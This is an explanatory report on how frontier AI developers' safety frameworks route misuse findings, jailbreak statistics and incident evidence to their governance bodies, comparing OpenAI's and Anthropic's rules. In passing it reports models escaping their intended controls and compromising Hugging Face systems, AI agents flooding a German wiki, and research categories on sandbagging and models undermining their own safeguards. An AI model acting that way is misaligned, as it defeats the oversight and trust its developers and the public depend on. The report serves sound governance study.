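# How frontier AI safety governance bodies formally receive post-deployment information

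## The decision-makers, the evidence, and the difference between "must" and "may"

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models sets out how it assesses and limits their most severe risks. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator that introduced the idea, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

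The documents differ considerably in wording but describe a similar process. A developer identifies the harms it considers worst and how a model could contribute to them. It then sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model crosses the framework's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The developer tests the model, adds safeguards if the model crosses a threshold, and estimates the residual risk, the risk that remains after accounting for the safeguards. Someone then has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

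METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks. None of the nine common elements it compared is a rule for getting evidence of misuse from the staff who find it to the people who decide.

### Who decides

A governance body is the person, committee or council that a framework names to judge risk or approve decisions. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy it. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group.

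Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives much of this work to one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy and, with the chief executive, approves the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over the post in 2024, as the company announced in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

Google DeepMind works through internal councils, including its Responsibility and Safety Council. The company added a governance section to its framework in April 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin.

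Senior leaders make the decisions at Meta, whose framework commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches the critical risk threshold if the company cannot mitigate the risk. xAI assigns risk owners, employees who are each responsible for a particular kind of risk. Its framework covers two broad categories, malicious use and loss of control.

### What a company learns after release

Post-deployment information is the evidence a developer gathers about a model once people, including the developer's own staff, are using it. The simplest kind is the misuse finding, in which an investigator looks into a suspicious account, concludes that the user employed the model for a prohibited harmful purpose, and usually bans the account. Trust-and-safety or threat-intelligence staff tend to hold these files. At OpenAI, the work falls to platform safety teams, which write and enforce the usage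 policies and monitor use. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, these teams also pass what they learn to the "upstream safety teams". The company describes the Safety Advisory Group separately in the same document and does not connect the group to this flow of information.

Other evidence is numerical. Developers run classifiers (automated filters that flag or block harmful requests) and track jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). The engineers and reviewers who run these safeguards can measure how often a jailbreak succeeds and how long a fix takes. An appendix to OpenAI's framework lists several such figures as possible measures of whether safeguards work, including the prevalence of jailbreaks in past deployments and the past performance of human monitoring teams. It also lists the results of bug bounties (rewards companies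 pay outsiders for finding flaws), which security or safeguards staff normally keep.

Users, journalists and regulators also report problems, and their reports go to customer support, the press office or the legal department. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, lists support tickets, external reporting forms, regulators and the press among the channels through which the company may detect a safety incident. Response teams then investigate, and the company also checks whether the incident is reportable, meaning that a law or code obliges the company to report it to an authority.

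Models used inside a company also produce evidence, which security and research staff usually see first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors on the company's training and evaluation runs that page the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. About a month later, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and began rolling out a new internal process for reporting such problems (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

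The evidence is scattered at first, and governance bodies hold almost none of it. A company can address this by making someone responsible for reporting it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, assigned the company's Preparedness team to monitor risks and send regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. Such an arrangement lasts only as long as the team does. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

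More rigorous testing before release does not remove the need for post-deployment information. OpenAI treats any one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use and misuse. A model can become more dangerous after release without changing, because people keep improving the software built around models and the techniques for drawing out their abilities.

Safeguards can also become less effective over time. Anthropic expects its protections against chemical and biological misuse to hold but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. For a later stage of AI capability, it plans to build an internal red team (staff who attack the company's own safeguards) that is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programs. Because this is still a goal, Anthropic presumably learns things from outsiders that its own tests miss.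 Some harms barely show up in laboratory tests. OpenAI, for example, thinks monitoring after release suits influence operations better than evaluation before release.

Usage evidence is also limited because it includes only the misuse that investigators detect, and a clean record proves little about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. OpenAI calls past deployments an important source of information on existing risks, but adds that new kinds of severe risk may need significant safeguards before any harm has occurred.

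### Five questions to ask of a route

A formal route is a written rule by which evidence passes from the people who hold it to a governance body. Five questions bring out how much of a route a company has actually written down:

1. Who must send the evidence?
2. What must they send?
3. Who must receive it?
4. When must this happen?
5. What must the recipient then do?

The answer to the fourth question separates scheduled routes from triggered ones. A scheduled route operates at fixed intervals, whatever has happened, while a triggered route operates only when a stated event occurs, such as a launch or a serious incident. If a company's only trigger is a launch, investigators who make an alarming discovery a week after one model comes out have no obligation to tell the governance body until the next model is ready.

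The fifth question needs the most care because receiving evidence, considering it and acting on it are different. A board member who gets a report by email has received it, but has considered it only if they weighed it in reaching a judgment. Acting on it means changing something, for instance by restricting access to the model or adding a safeguard.

Companies often split these steps between people. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and decide on any plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, ordinarily receive the report after approval. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group considers and recommends, and the company's leadership acts.

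A duty to consider requires a named body to take a stated kind of evidence into account, while a permission to consider allows the body to do so without requiring it to. Even a duty to consider does not dictate the decision, so a council can read damning evidence about a model, discuss it properly and still leave the model on sale.

Companies set the strength of a rule mostly through the verb. "Will" and "is responsible for" both create a duty. For example, OpenAI commits that every six months it "will in any event determine" whether to update its report on its most capable models. It must make that decision even if little has happened, although it also lists circumstances in which it will consider an update unnecessary.

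"Will, as appropriate" is weaker. Under the same framework, OpenAI will update the report "as appropriate" if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting a model's risks. The company has to address the matter, but it judges what is appropriate. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses "as appropriate" to qualify the company's review of post-market monitoring, the regulators' term for watching a product after its release. It adds that the company "strives" to learn from that monitoring, which is a promise to try.

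The word "may" creates no duty. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations when it has reason to believe a model's risk profile has changed, so it could skip them entirely without breaking a promise. xAI, in a passage that METR quotes, introduces its whole framework as a set of thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize".

A policy can also omit a type of evidence, neither requiring nor explicitly permitting a decision-maker to receive it. Anthropic lists six duties of its Responsible Scaling Officer, which include receiving and addressing reports that the company may have broken its own policy, but not receiving misuse findings. The company states that the list is not exhaustive, so the officer can still ask for them. In practice, omitting the evidence differs only a little from saying "may", but with written permission staff at least know that the evidence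 is welcome.

Much of the text in these documents is in the plain present tense, which is hard to grade because it could be a promise or merely a description of current practice. OpenAI, for example, writes that it "maintains response teams". The difference matters more now that California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. It also matters because outsiders have little besides the wording to judge by. Williams and Freund observe that even Anthropic's newer transparency measures rest largely on self-reporting.

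Three invented clauses show how the questions and the verbs work together. The first is a full duty:

> The head of investigations will send the findings to the Safety Council within five working days of confirming that someone used a model to develop a weapon or attack a computer network. Within ten days of receiving the findings, the Council will consider them and record whether the model's residual risk is still acceptable and what must change.

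The next is a duty that falls on "we":

> If we find serious evidence of misuse, we will review whether our safeguards are still adequate.

And this is a bare permission:

> When it assesses a model, the Safety Council may take account of information from post-deployment monitoring.

| Question | Full duty | Duty on "we" | Bare permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must send? | The head of investigations | No one in particular | No one |
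| What must they send? | Findings on weapons and network attacks | Unstated | Nothing |
| Who must receive it? | The Safety Council | No one in particular | No one |
| When? | Within five working days of confirmation | After "we" find the evidence, with no deadline | During an assessment, if at all |
| What must the recipient do? | Consider the findings within ten days and record a decision | Someone must review the safeguards | Nothing |

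The full duty still does not cover fraud or influence operations. The time limit starts only when investigators confirm a case, so a slow investigation delays every later step. But an auditor could check each step: who sent what, on which day, and what the Council wrote down.

OpenAI has made a real commitment that closely resembles the clause about "we". If it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it promises to validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. This is a duty, and the company would break it if nobody carried out a review. But an engineer could do all of this in an afternoon, and the Safety Advisory Group might never hear of it. That is probably appropriate for a small flaw, since no senior committee can examine every jailbreak. It looks much less adequate when the finding undercuts the committee's reasons for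 recommending the release.

The bare permission has the opposite fault, because it names the right body but requires nothing of that body or of anyone who might give it information. A power to demand information would help. The safety committee of OpenAI's board, for example, can require reports from the company's leadership, but it has to know that there is something to ask for.

Drafting habits may explain some of these gaps. METR's (2025) model framework puts post-market monitoring, responsibility for risk, and readiness for serious incidents under separate headings. This is a sensible layout, but a company could fill in every heading without requiring its monitoring staff to report to the person responsible for the risk.

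### Does a duty to assess risk imply a duty to look at misuse data?

Many frameworks contain no express duty to consider misuse findings but do oblige someone to assess residual risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is roughly in this position. There is an argument that a duty to look at misuse data follows anyway:

1. The governance body must assess residual risk.
2. Residual risk depends on how well the safeguards hold up against the people who try to get past them.
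3. Where a model or its safeguards are already in use, misuse findings and jailbreak statistics are among the best evidence of how well the safeguards hold up.
4. Anyone who must assess something must consider the important evidence available.
5. So the governance body must consider misuse findings and jailbreak statistics.

The second premise is nearly true by definition. The third has good support in the companies' documents. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those it built for earlier ones, so an old model's record is evidence about a new one. Google DeepMind considers "the historical incidence and severity of related events" when it judges residual risk from misuse. The best textual support for the fourth premise is OpenAI's description of the Safety Advisory Group's job, which makes the group responsible for reviewing the relevant reports "and all other relevant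 materials". If misuse findings are relevant to residual risk, the group seems to have to read them.

The objection is that an assessor can assess residual risk with pre-release tests alone. The assessor could commission a red team, measure the classifiers on a set of harmful requests, reason through the likely attacks and write down a conclusion. That would count as assessing residual risk, because the word "assess" doesn't specify what evidence to use.

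The frameworks offer some support for this reading. OpenAI describes evaluations as the means that help it assess residual risk. Its list of safeguard measures includes jailbreak prevalence, alongside red-teaming, as something it could consider, and it warns that the list is not definitive. Google DeepMind introduces its considerations with "such as", and an assessor could satisfy the one about past events with public reports of attacks, without consulting the company's own records. Anthropic commits to documenting its evaluations and, "as appropriate", the other evidence it considered. That obliges it to disclose what it weighed, but not to weigh any particular evidence. A model with entirely new capabilities and safeguards also has no misuse record, yet the company must still assess it, so assessment without misuse data has to be possible.

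This last point proves less than it seems to. An assessor may be able to do without misuse data when none exists, but should not ignore it when it does. Similarly, an engineer can estimate the strength of an unbuilt bridge from the drawings alone, but once the bridge is standing and reports of cracks are readily available, the engineer should read those too.

Still, the argument supports only a narrower conclusion. An assessor who knows of a finding that contradicts the test results cannot ignore it and claim to have estimated the remaining risk. But a duty to assess does not oblige investigators to send their files to anyone, and a group can hardly review "relevant materials" that nobody has told it about. The implied duty also arises only when an assessment is due, so it does nothing about a finding that turns up between assessments. It bars a governance body from deliberately ignoring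 evidence, but it offers little protection in what is probably the more common case, where investigators ban an account, fix the flaw and move on to the next one.

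## Review tied to a launch: OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the Safety Advisory Group its powers and duties. The company published the framework as a beta in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026, but version 2 still appears to be in force. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI used the framework to designate a model called Astra as its first to reach the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. The announcement, *Path to Astra*, links to the page where OpenAI released version 2.

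Version 2 requires the group to judge a model before launch but gives it much weaker duties afterward. OpenAI promises in only one place that the group "will receive" information on a recurring basis, and that information concerns risks the company is still researching, not misuse of its products.

### From test results to a decision

The process begins when OpenAI plans a deployment. OpenAI applies version 2 to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report already addresses the risks. Its examples include every frontier model it plans to release and any AI agent that substantially advances the state of the art, even if only employees will use it. They also include existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, such as when OpenAI releases the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone run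 it). The group decides unclear cases.

Staff then run a set of automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The group receives the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, or conclude that it has not. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

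A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers the protections. It should set out the ways in which the deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, and details of how well they work. It should also estimate the residual risk and disclose notable limitations in the information. The group then makes one of three findings:

1. It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and it recommends deployment.
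2. It wants further evaluation of the safeguards.
3. It finds the safeguards insufficient and recommends different deployment conditions, or more or better safeguards.

The recommendation goes to the chief executive or a designee, whom the framework calls "OpenAI Leadership". Leadership decides on the launch and accepts any remaining risk. It also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", and leadership can decide without it. In an emergency, this lets the chief executive withdraw a dangerous model without waiting for a meeting. But the rule also covers non-emergencies and less cautious decisions, so leadership could release a model before the group has finished its review. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

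Even if the evidence always reached the group, it would therefore reach only advisers, whom leadership can overrule. OpenAI promises to document the reports made to the group, along with its decisions and reasoning. If leadership went ahead against the group's advice, there should at least be a record of what the group had seen.

### Where evidence from use can enter

OpenAI says the group will judge a model's safeguards by considering the model's capabilities, the associated risks, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the baseline risk that already exists from other deployments. To assess that baseline, the group must review other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds, including any public evidence about their safeguards. This is the group's only explicit duty to look at models already in use, and it does not cover OpenAI's own models.

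The company's own experience can enter in five other ways, none of which amounts to a full duty.

One is the remark about the value of past deployments as a source of information. It appears in a footnote about threat models, which are accounts of how someone could use a capability to cause severe harm. The group is responsible for reviewing and approving these threat models. The footnote describes where information comes from, but it doesn't oblige anyone to give the group misuse findings or to revise a threat model because of them.

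The promise to review safeguards on "reasonable evidence" that they are failing is stronger because it applies at any time, but, as the previous section explained, it does not name a body. OpenAI placed the promise directly after its description of the group's findings but did not add a requirement that the group reconsider a finding when a safeguard fails, though that would have been the natural place for one.

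The appendix's possible measures of safeguards include jailbreak figures and whether user reports from past deployments show models acting against human values. These are only illustrations, but OpenAI commits to identifying, for each safeguard, a measure of its effectiveness and a threshold it should meet. If the company picks jailbreak prevalence for a launch, the figure belongs in the Safeguards Report and the group has to weigh it, but if the company relies on red-teaming instead, the group may never see the figure.

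The clearest language concerns OpenAI's Research Categories, which are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for formal tracking. The five categories include "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than it would in real use, and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards. OpenAI will "periodically" review the latest research and findings on each category. The Safety Advisory Group will receive the results and evaluate whether they justify recommending a change to the company's practices or the framework. The group therefore has a duty to consider these results whether or not a launch is planned. Evidence that a deployed model had sabotaged its safeguards would plausibly count as a finding. A report that criminals had used a model to write malware would not, because cybersecurity is a Tracked Category and is reviewed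 at launch.

Finally, a fast track covers the rare case in which a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for example because the company's understanding of a model's safety has changed. Under version 2, OpenAI "can request" that the group process a report urgently, and the group's chair "should" coordinate an immediate response with leadership. This is the only provision clearly suited to bringing an alarming misuse finding to the group between launches, but nobody is required to use it.

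| Opening in version 2 | Who must send? | What must they send? | Who must receive it? | When? | What must the recipient do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote on past deployments | No one in particular | Unstated | No one, though the group approves threat models | Unstated | Nothing specific to this evidence |
| Review on "reasonable evidence" | No one in particular | Evidence of failing safeguards | No one in particular | When "we" find it, with no deadline | Someone must validate it and review the safeguards |
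| Illustrative measures | Whoever compiles the Safeguards Report, if OpenAI chooses the measure | The chosen figures | The group | Before a covered launch | Assess whether the safeguards suffice |
| Research Category reviews | No one in particular | Results of the reviews | The group | "Periodically" | Evaluate whether to recommend changes |
| Fast track | No one, but "we" can ask | A report on a fast-developing risk | The group | Urgently, if someone asks | Process the report |

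Suppose that three weeks after a launch, OpenAI's investigators confirm that several users got past a model's safeguards and obtained detailed help with a pathogen. The investigators ban the accounts. Because the finding is reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working, the framework requires someone to validate it and review the safeguards. Engineers then block the technique. The Safety Advisory Group may know nothing about the case, even though everyone has followed the framework. An employee could ask for the fast track, but if the fix seems to hold, the case may not look like a rapidly developing risk.

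The next opportunity is the next launch. If OpenAI is releasing a frontier model, the Safeguards Report should describe how well the safeguards work, and whoever writes it should mention the pathogen case if they know about it. But they may work on a different team from the investigators and may never have heard of it. For a smaller release, OpenAI may not need a new report, because an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risk. That could be the same report whose conclusions the investigators have just undermined.

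OpenAI applies the framework to significant changes in deployment conditions that leave an old report "no longer reasonably applicable". The examples are things the company does, such as adding features or enabling fine-tuning. A discovery about how people are abusing an unchanged product doesn't fit this wording well, so it may not trigger a new review.

The gap may be smaller in practice. The group is responsible for continuing oversight of how well the whole framework works, which would be hard to do without hearing about serious failures. Its members are leaders from across the company, so some of them probably hear about such failures anyway. OpenAI also noted in version 2 that it was deploying models more often than ever, and if launches come every few weeks, reviews tied to them are also frequent. This last reason is the weakest because launch frequency depends on commercial and technical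 plans. A company that slowed its releases after a serious incident would also give its safety advisers fewer scheduled occasions to examine the evidence.

### The monthly report that version 2 dropped

The December 2023 beta of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would have handled the pathogen case better. It made the Preparedness team responsible for collecting information on "monitored misuse", red-teaming results and intelligence. The team also had to look for new kinds of risk, forecast changes in the level of catastrophic risk, and propose protective actions. It was to report on all this monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership and the board.

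This comes close to a full duty because it specifies the sender, the contents, the recipients and the interval. The investigators' finding would normally have reached the group within about a month, whether or not a launch was approaching.

The beta also introduced a Scorecard, which recorded how risky OpenAI judged its models to be before and after safeguards and was to be updated frequently, based partly on observed misuse. The persuasion entry in a mock-up of the Scorecard gives the share of users who use the model for political persuasion and states whether investigators have found any election campaign relying on it. The figures are placeholders, but the entry shows that OpenAI had considered how to present a misuse statistic alongside test results. OpenAI also expected its monitoring of real-world misuse to inform changes to the tests.

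The beta was weakest in what it required the group to do with the information it received. The group had to assess the merits of each "case" submitted to it, meaning a proposed change with evidence for and against. If a monthly report described worrying misuse but proposed no change, the group did not clearly have to decide anything. The group's chair, the company's leadership or the board could also change the reporting interval, and the beta stated no maximum. The rule against filibustering appears in both the beta and the current version, so the group was as powerless against leadership then as it is now.

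Version 2 kept the group, leadership's final say and the fast track, but an unspecified "we", rather than the Preparedness team, could now request the fast track. It dropped the monthly report and the Scorecard, and it does not mention the Preparedness team. In a change log listing twelve key changes, OpenAI acknowledges that it was giving lower priority to safety drills, the emergency exercises that the beta recommended at least yearly, but does not mention the monthly report or the Scorecard. OpenAI may have continued the reports internally, but the published framework no longer requires them.

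In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, OpenAI promised clearer guidance on how it evaluates and governs its models. That is a fair description of the guidance on launches. The beta had no equivalent of the Safeguards Report, and it checked safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, a method OpenAI now calls "flawed". The two versions seem to have different strengths, and OpenAI could have kept the monthly report alongside the new launch documents.

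The revision also narrowed what the group must form a view on. OpenAI removed persuasion, one of the beta's four tracked risks, from version 2 because it did not meet the new definition of severe harm. The company said it would handle the risk in other ways, including its investigations of influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that the beta's Critical level described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest, that society could hardly be left to deal with such a model, and that a company should track such risks long before they become problems. Investigators may learn a great deal about how propagandists use OpenAI's models, but the group no longer has a tracked category in which to weigh that evidence.

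### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, its document for Californian and European rules, in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, but the newer framework covers a wider range of harm. It counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's bar for severe harm. It also brings back persuasion, under the name "harmful manipulation", although OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory.

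Evidence from use has a more regular role here than in version 2. OpenAI writes that its risk assessments draw on post-release monitoring, insights from other deployed models and, if applicable, investigations of serious incidents. It also says it relies on threat intelligence and other monitoring after launch to tell whether a model needs more safeguards. OpenAI describes these practices in the present tense and does not identify who has to look at the results. It says an assessment "may" take place after deployment, which leaves open when the evidence will be considered.

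Before accepting a model's risks, OpenAI documents why they are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform this document "as available and appropriate", so the group can help define what would invalidate a launch decision, such as a jailbreak that works reliably against the biological safeguards. But OpenAI does not commit to telling the group if one of these conditions occurs.

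Under OpenAI's incident response plan, staff first assess whether an event qualifies as an AI safety incident, determine its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". After the investigation, the company works on longer-term fixes and "may" hold a retrospective to record what it learned. The framework only summarizes the plan, and the summary doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group, though the full plan may well include it among the teams to notify.

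The most precise timing belongs to the six-monthly decision on whether to update the Model Report, which documents a model's risk assessment and safeguards. OpenAI lists three situations in which it will not consider an update necessary:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code of practice.

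The exception for unchanged capabilities matters most for misuse. If attackers spend six months learning to defeat a model's safeguards, the scheduled decision can still end with no update because the model's capabilities have not changed. OpenAI's separate promise to update the report "as appropriate" when something undermines the case for accepting the risks, such as a serious incident, partly covers this situation. However, that promise applies only to models subject to the EU's AI Act. Because the scheduled decision depends mainly on what the model can do, OpenAI relies on somebody recognizing a trigger when people's behavior toward the model changes.

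The exception for an upcoming model is easier to defend because the new launch will require its own assessment. It would be more reassuring if that assessment had to include the old model's misuse record.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework names the Safety Advisory Group in only three places. The group informs the case for accepting a model's risks, may have help from outside experts when it assesses a proposed deployment, and is one of several bodies and officers that may propose changes to the framework. It is not a named recipient of post-release monitoring, incident investigations or the six-monthly decision. OpenAI must also assess the framework at least once a year, and may consider incidents elsewhere in the industry, among other factors. This assessment involves the legal department's judgment of what is relevant, but the group has no stated part in it.

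### Revisions and disputes in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their intended controls and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fried and Sabin. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fit the systems it was building, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The other reason for the rewrite was growing evidence that Astra might be at the Critical threshold. In a statement quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI said it needed an approach broader than the current framework.

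In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no models with Critical capabilities and expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level. It designated Astra as Critical two weeks after announcing the rewrite, apparently before the new text was ready. This broke no promise, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation, but it left the group with rules that say little about Critical models beyond requiring safeguards during development and a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate ones.

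The company's immediate changes were mostly about collecting evidence inside its own systems. It made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models. Constantin reports that the system checks every token, the small unit of text that a model processes, and requires roughly 20% extra computing. That is a considerable increase, and the monitoring should produce much better information about what models do during training. Information about what customers do with released models comes from other systems, and this announcement did not change how it is routed.

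Meanwhile, a dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team left it unclear who would prepare the evidence for the group. The Financial Times reported that the company had divided the work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI told Constantin that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts specialists lead the work on individual risks, but they differ on whether those people still form a team. Eight months earlier, the company had been looking for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

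The dispute matters less for the formal routes than it would have in 2023. If the beta framework were still in force, disbanding the team would have removed the sender of the required monthly report, and OpenAI would have had to appoint another or break its own rule. Version 2 gives the team no duties, so the company could reorganize it without changing the framework. As a result, outsiders can't tell from the framework who is now supposed to report problems to the Safety Advisory Group. Constantin is concerned that no single team has the whole picture any more. A head of safety who receives reports from every specialist could still assemble one, if that were made part of the job.

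OpenAI did set firm deadlines in September 2026 for disclosing a different kind of evidence, cases in which its models behave in unexpected or concerning ways. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose these cases. According to Fried and Sabin, any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it and place it on one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally complex ones involving other companies, take longer. Security and legal obligations can also delay the details. An employee whose call for disclosure is overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

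This route gets mixed answers to the five questions. Employees may report but don't have to, and the procedure covers misbehavior by models, not misuse by customers. The reviewers, the deadlines and the result, publication, are all clear. The Safety Advisory Group has no role in the procedure as Fried and Sabin describe it. But the group could read the published reports, so a rule written for the public may turn out to be one of its more dependable ways to learn about misaligned models.

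The right to appeal to senior leadership addresses only part of the problem, because leaders can also withhold information. OpenAI had promised the procedure after confirming its role in an incident in which AI agents filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it. If that is right, the evidence had already reached senior leadership, but the company lacked a rule about what had to happen next. The new deadlines supply one for disclosure, but they don't require anyone to reconsider whether a model's risks are still acceptable.

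OpenAI's latest general account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates from 18 November 2026. It follows a model from research through internal use to public release, describing containment, monitoring and protection against misuse, and covers incident response and disclosure under a separate heading. It can show how OpenAI works now, but the Safety Advisory Group's duties still depend on the Preparedness Framework and whatever replaces it.

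A better route may come from OpenAI's plans for training. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organized argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's early guidelines for this documentation include investigating misalignment incidents, and the company is working on a framework to codify the guidelines. If the framework specifies who must approve the documents, findings from past incidents could reach a decision-maker before each major training run continues, well before a launch. The framework would need a separate clause to cover findings about misuse by customers.

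## Review at fixed intervals: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic conducts its main risk review through Risk Reports due every three to six months, so a finding does not have to wait for the next launch, as it may at OpenAI. This schedule sets when the Responsible Scaling Officer must judge the company's risks, but Anthropic does not require anyone to give the officer misuse findings for that review.

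The current rules are in version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, described it on 6 November as the latest version.

### The officer's six duties

Anthropic lists these duties for the officer:

1. proposing updates to the policy as needed;
2. approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments;
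3. reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
4. overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources;
5. receiving and addressing reports of potential noncompliance;
6. making judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

Only the fifth duty is about information that other people bring to the officer, and Anthropic has a proper reporting channel for it. Staff can report a suspected breach, anonymously or by name, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, they can go to a Board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct confirmed breaches and document the findings. The Board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, and Anthropic must notify it promptly of any confirmed breach that involves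 a material safety risk. In early 2026 the company also gave employees a way to ask informally about possible violations, according to Anthropic (2026). The channel lacks only a fixed deadline and a requirement that staff report suspected breaches.

Misuse findings have no comparable route. If an investigator confirms that a customer broke Anthropic's rules by seeking help with a nerve agent, that does not necessarily mean Anthropic broke the rules it sets for itself.

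Some findings would count as both. If the investigator discovered that the classifiers meant to block such requests were switched off for that customer, that would look like potential noncompliance, and the officer would have to deal with it if somebody reported it. If the classifiers were running as Anthropic had described and the customer got past them anyway, Anthropic would have kept its promise, because it gives no guarantee against attackers who adapt. Nobody would have to tell the officer about the second case, even though it may be more worrying.

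The officer could probably close this gap without amending the policy. The officer approves deployments on the basis of risk assessments and also interprets the policy, and so could rule that an assessment is inadequate unless it accounts for misuse findings. That ruling would be sensible, but it would depend on who held the post.

### From a draft to the officer's decision

Each Risk Report has a coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. The report covers every model publicly available on that date. It also covers models used only inside the company if they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report.

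Anthropic's subject-matter experts assess the risks and write a draft report. The company then asks for internal feedback, particularly on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It usually consults trusted outsiders as well. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and the feedback and decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then promptly share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Board and the Trust must approve the report only if a major part of Anthropic's case is that its models add little to the risk other developers already create.

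The Responsible Scaling Officer has more authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations. If an investigator reads the draft report during the feedback stage and notices that it omits a serious jailbreak, the officer should receive that objection along with the draft. But Anthropic does not specify whose feedback it must seek, so the investigators may never see the draft. At least 200 employees receive the final, unredacted report, and one of them could still notice the omission after approval.

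The coverage date can add to the delay. If investigators close a case the day after that date, Anthropic can publish the report 30 days later without mentioning the case and publish the next one six months after that, so about seven months could pass before it had to account for what it had learned. Drafters may include later events but do not promise to include all of them. According to thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report had a coverage date of 15 July but also disclosed Anthropic's later discovery that it had again trained models on transcripts it had meant to exclude. The newsletter comments that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

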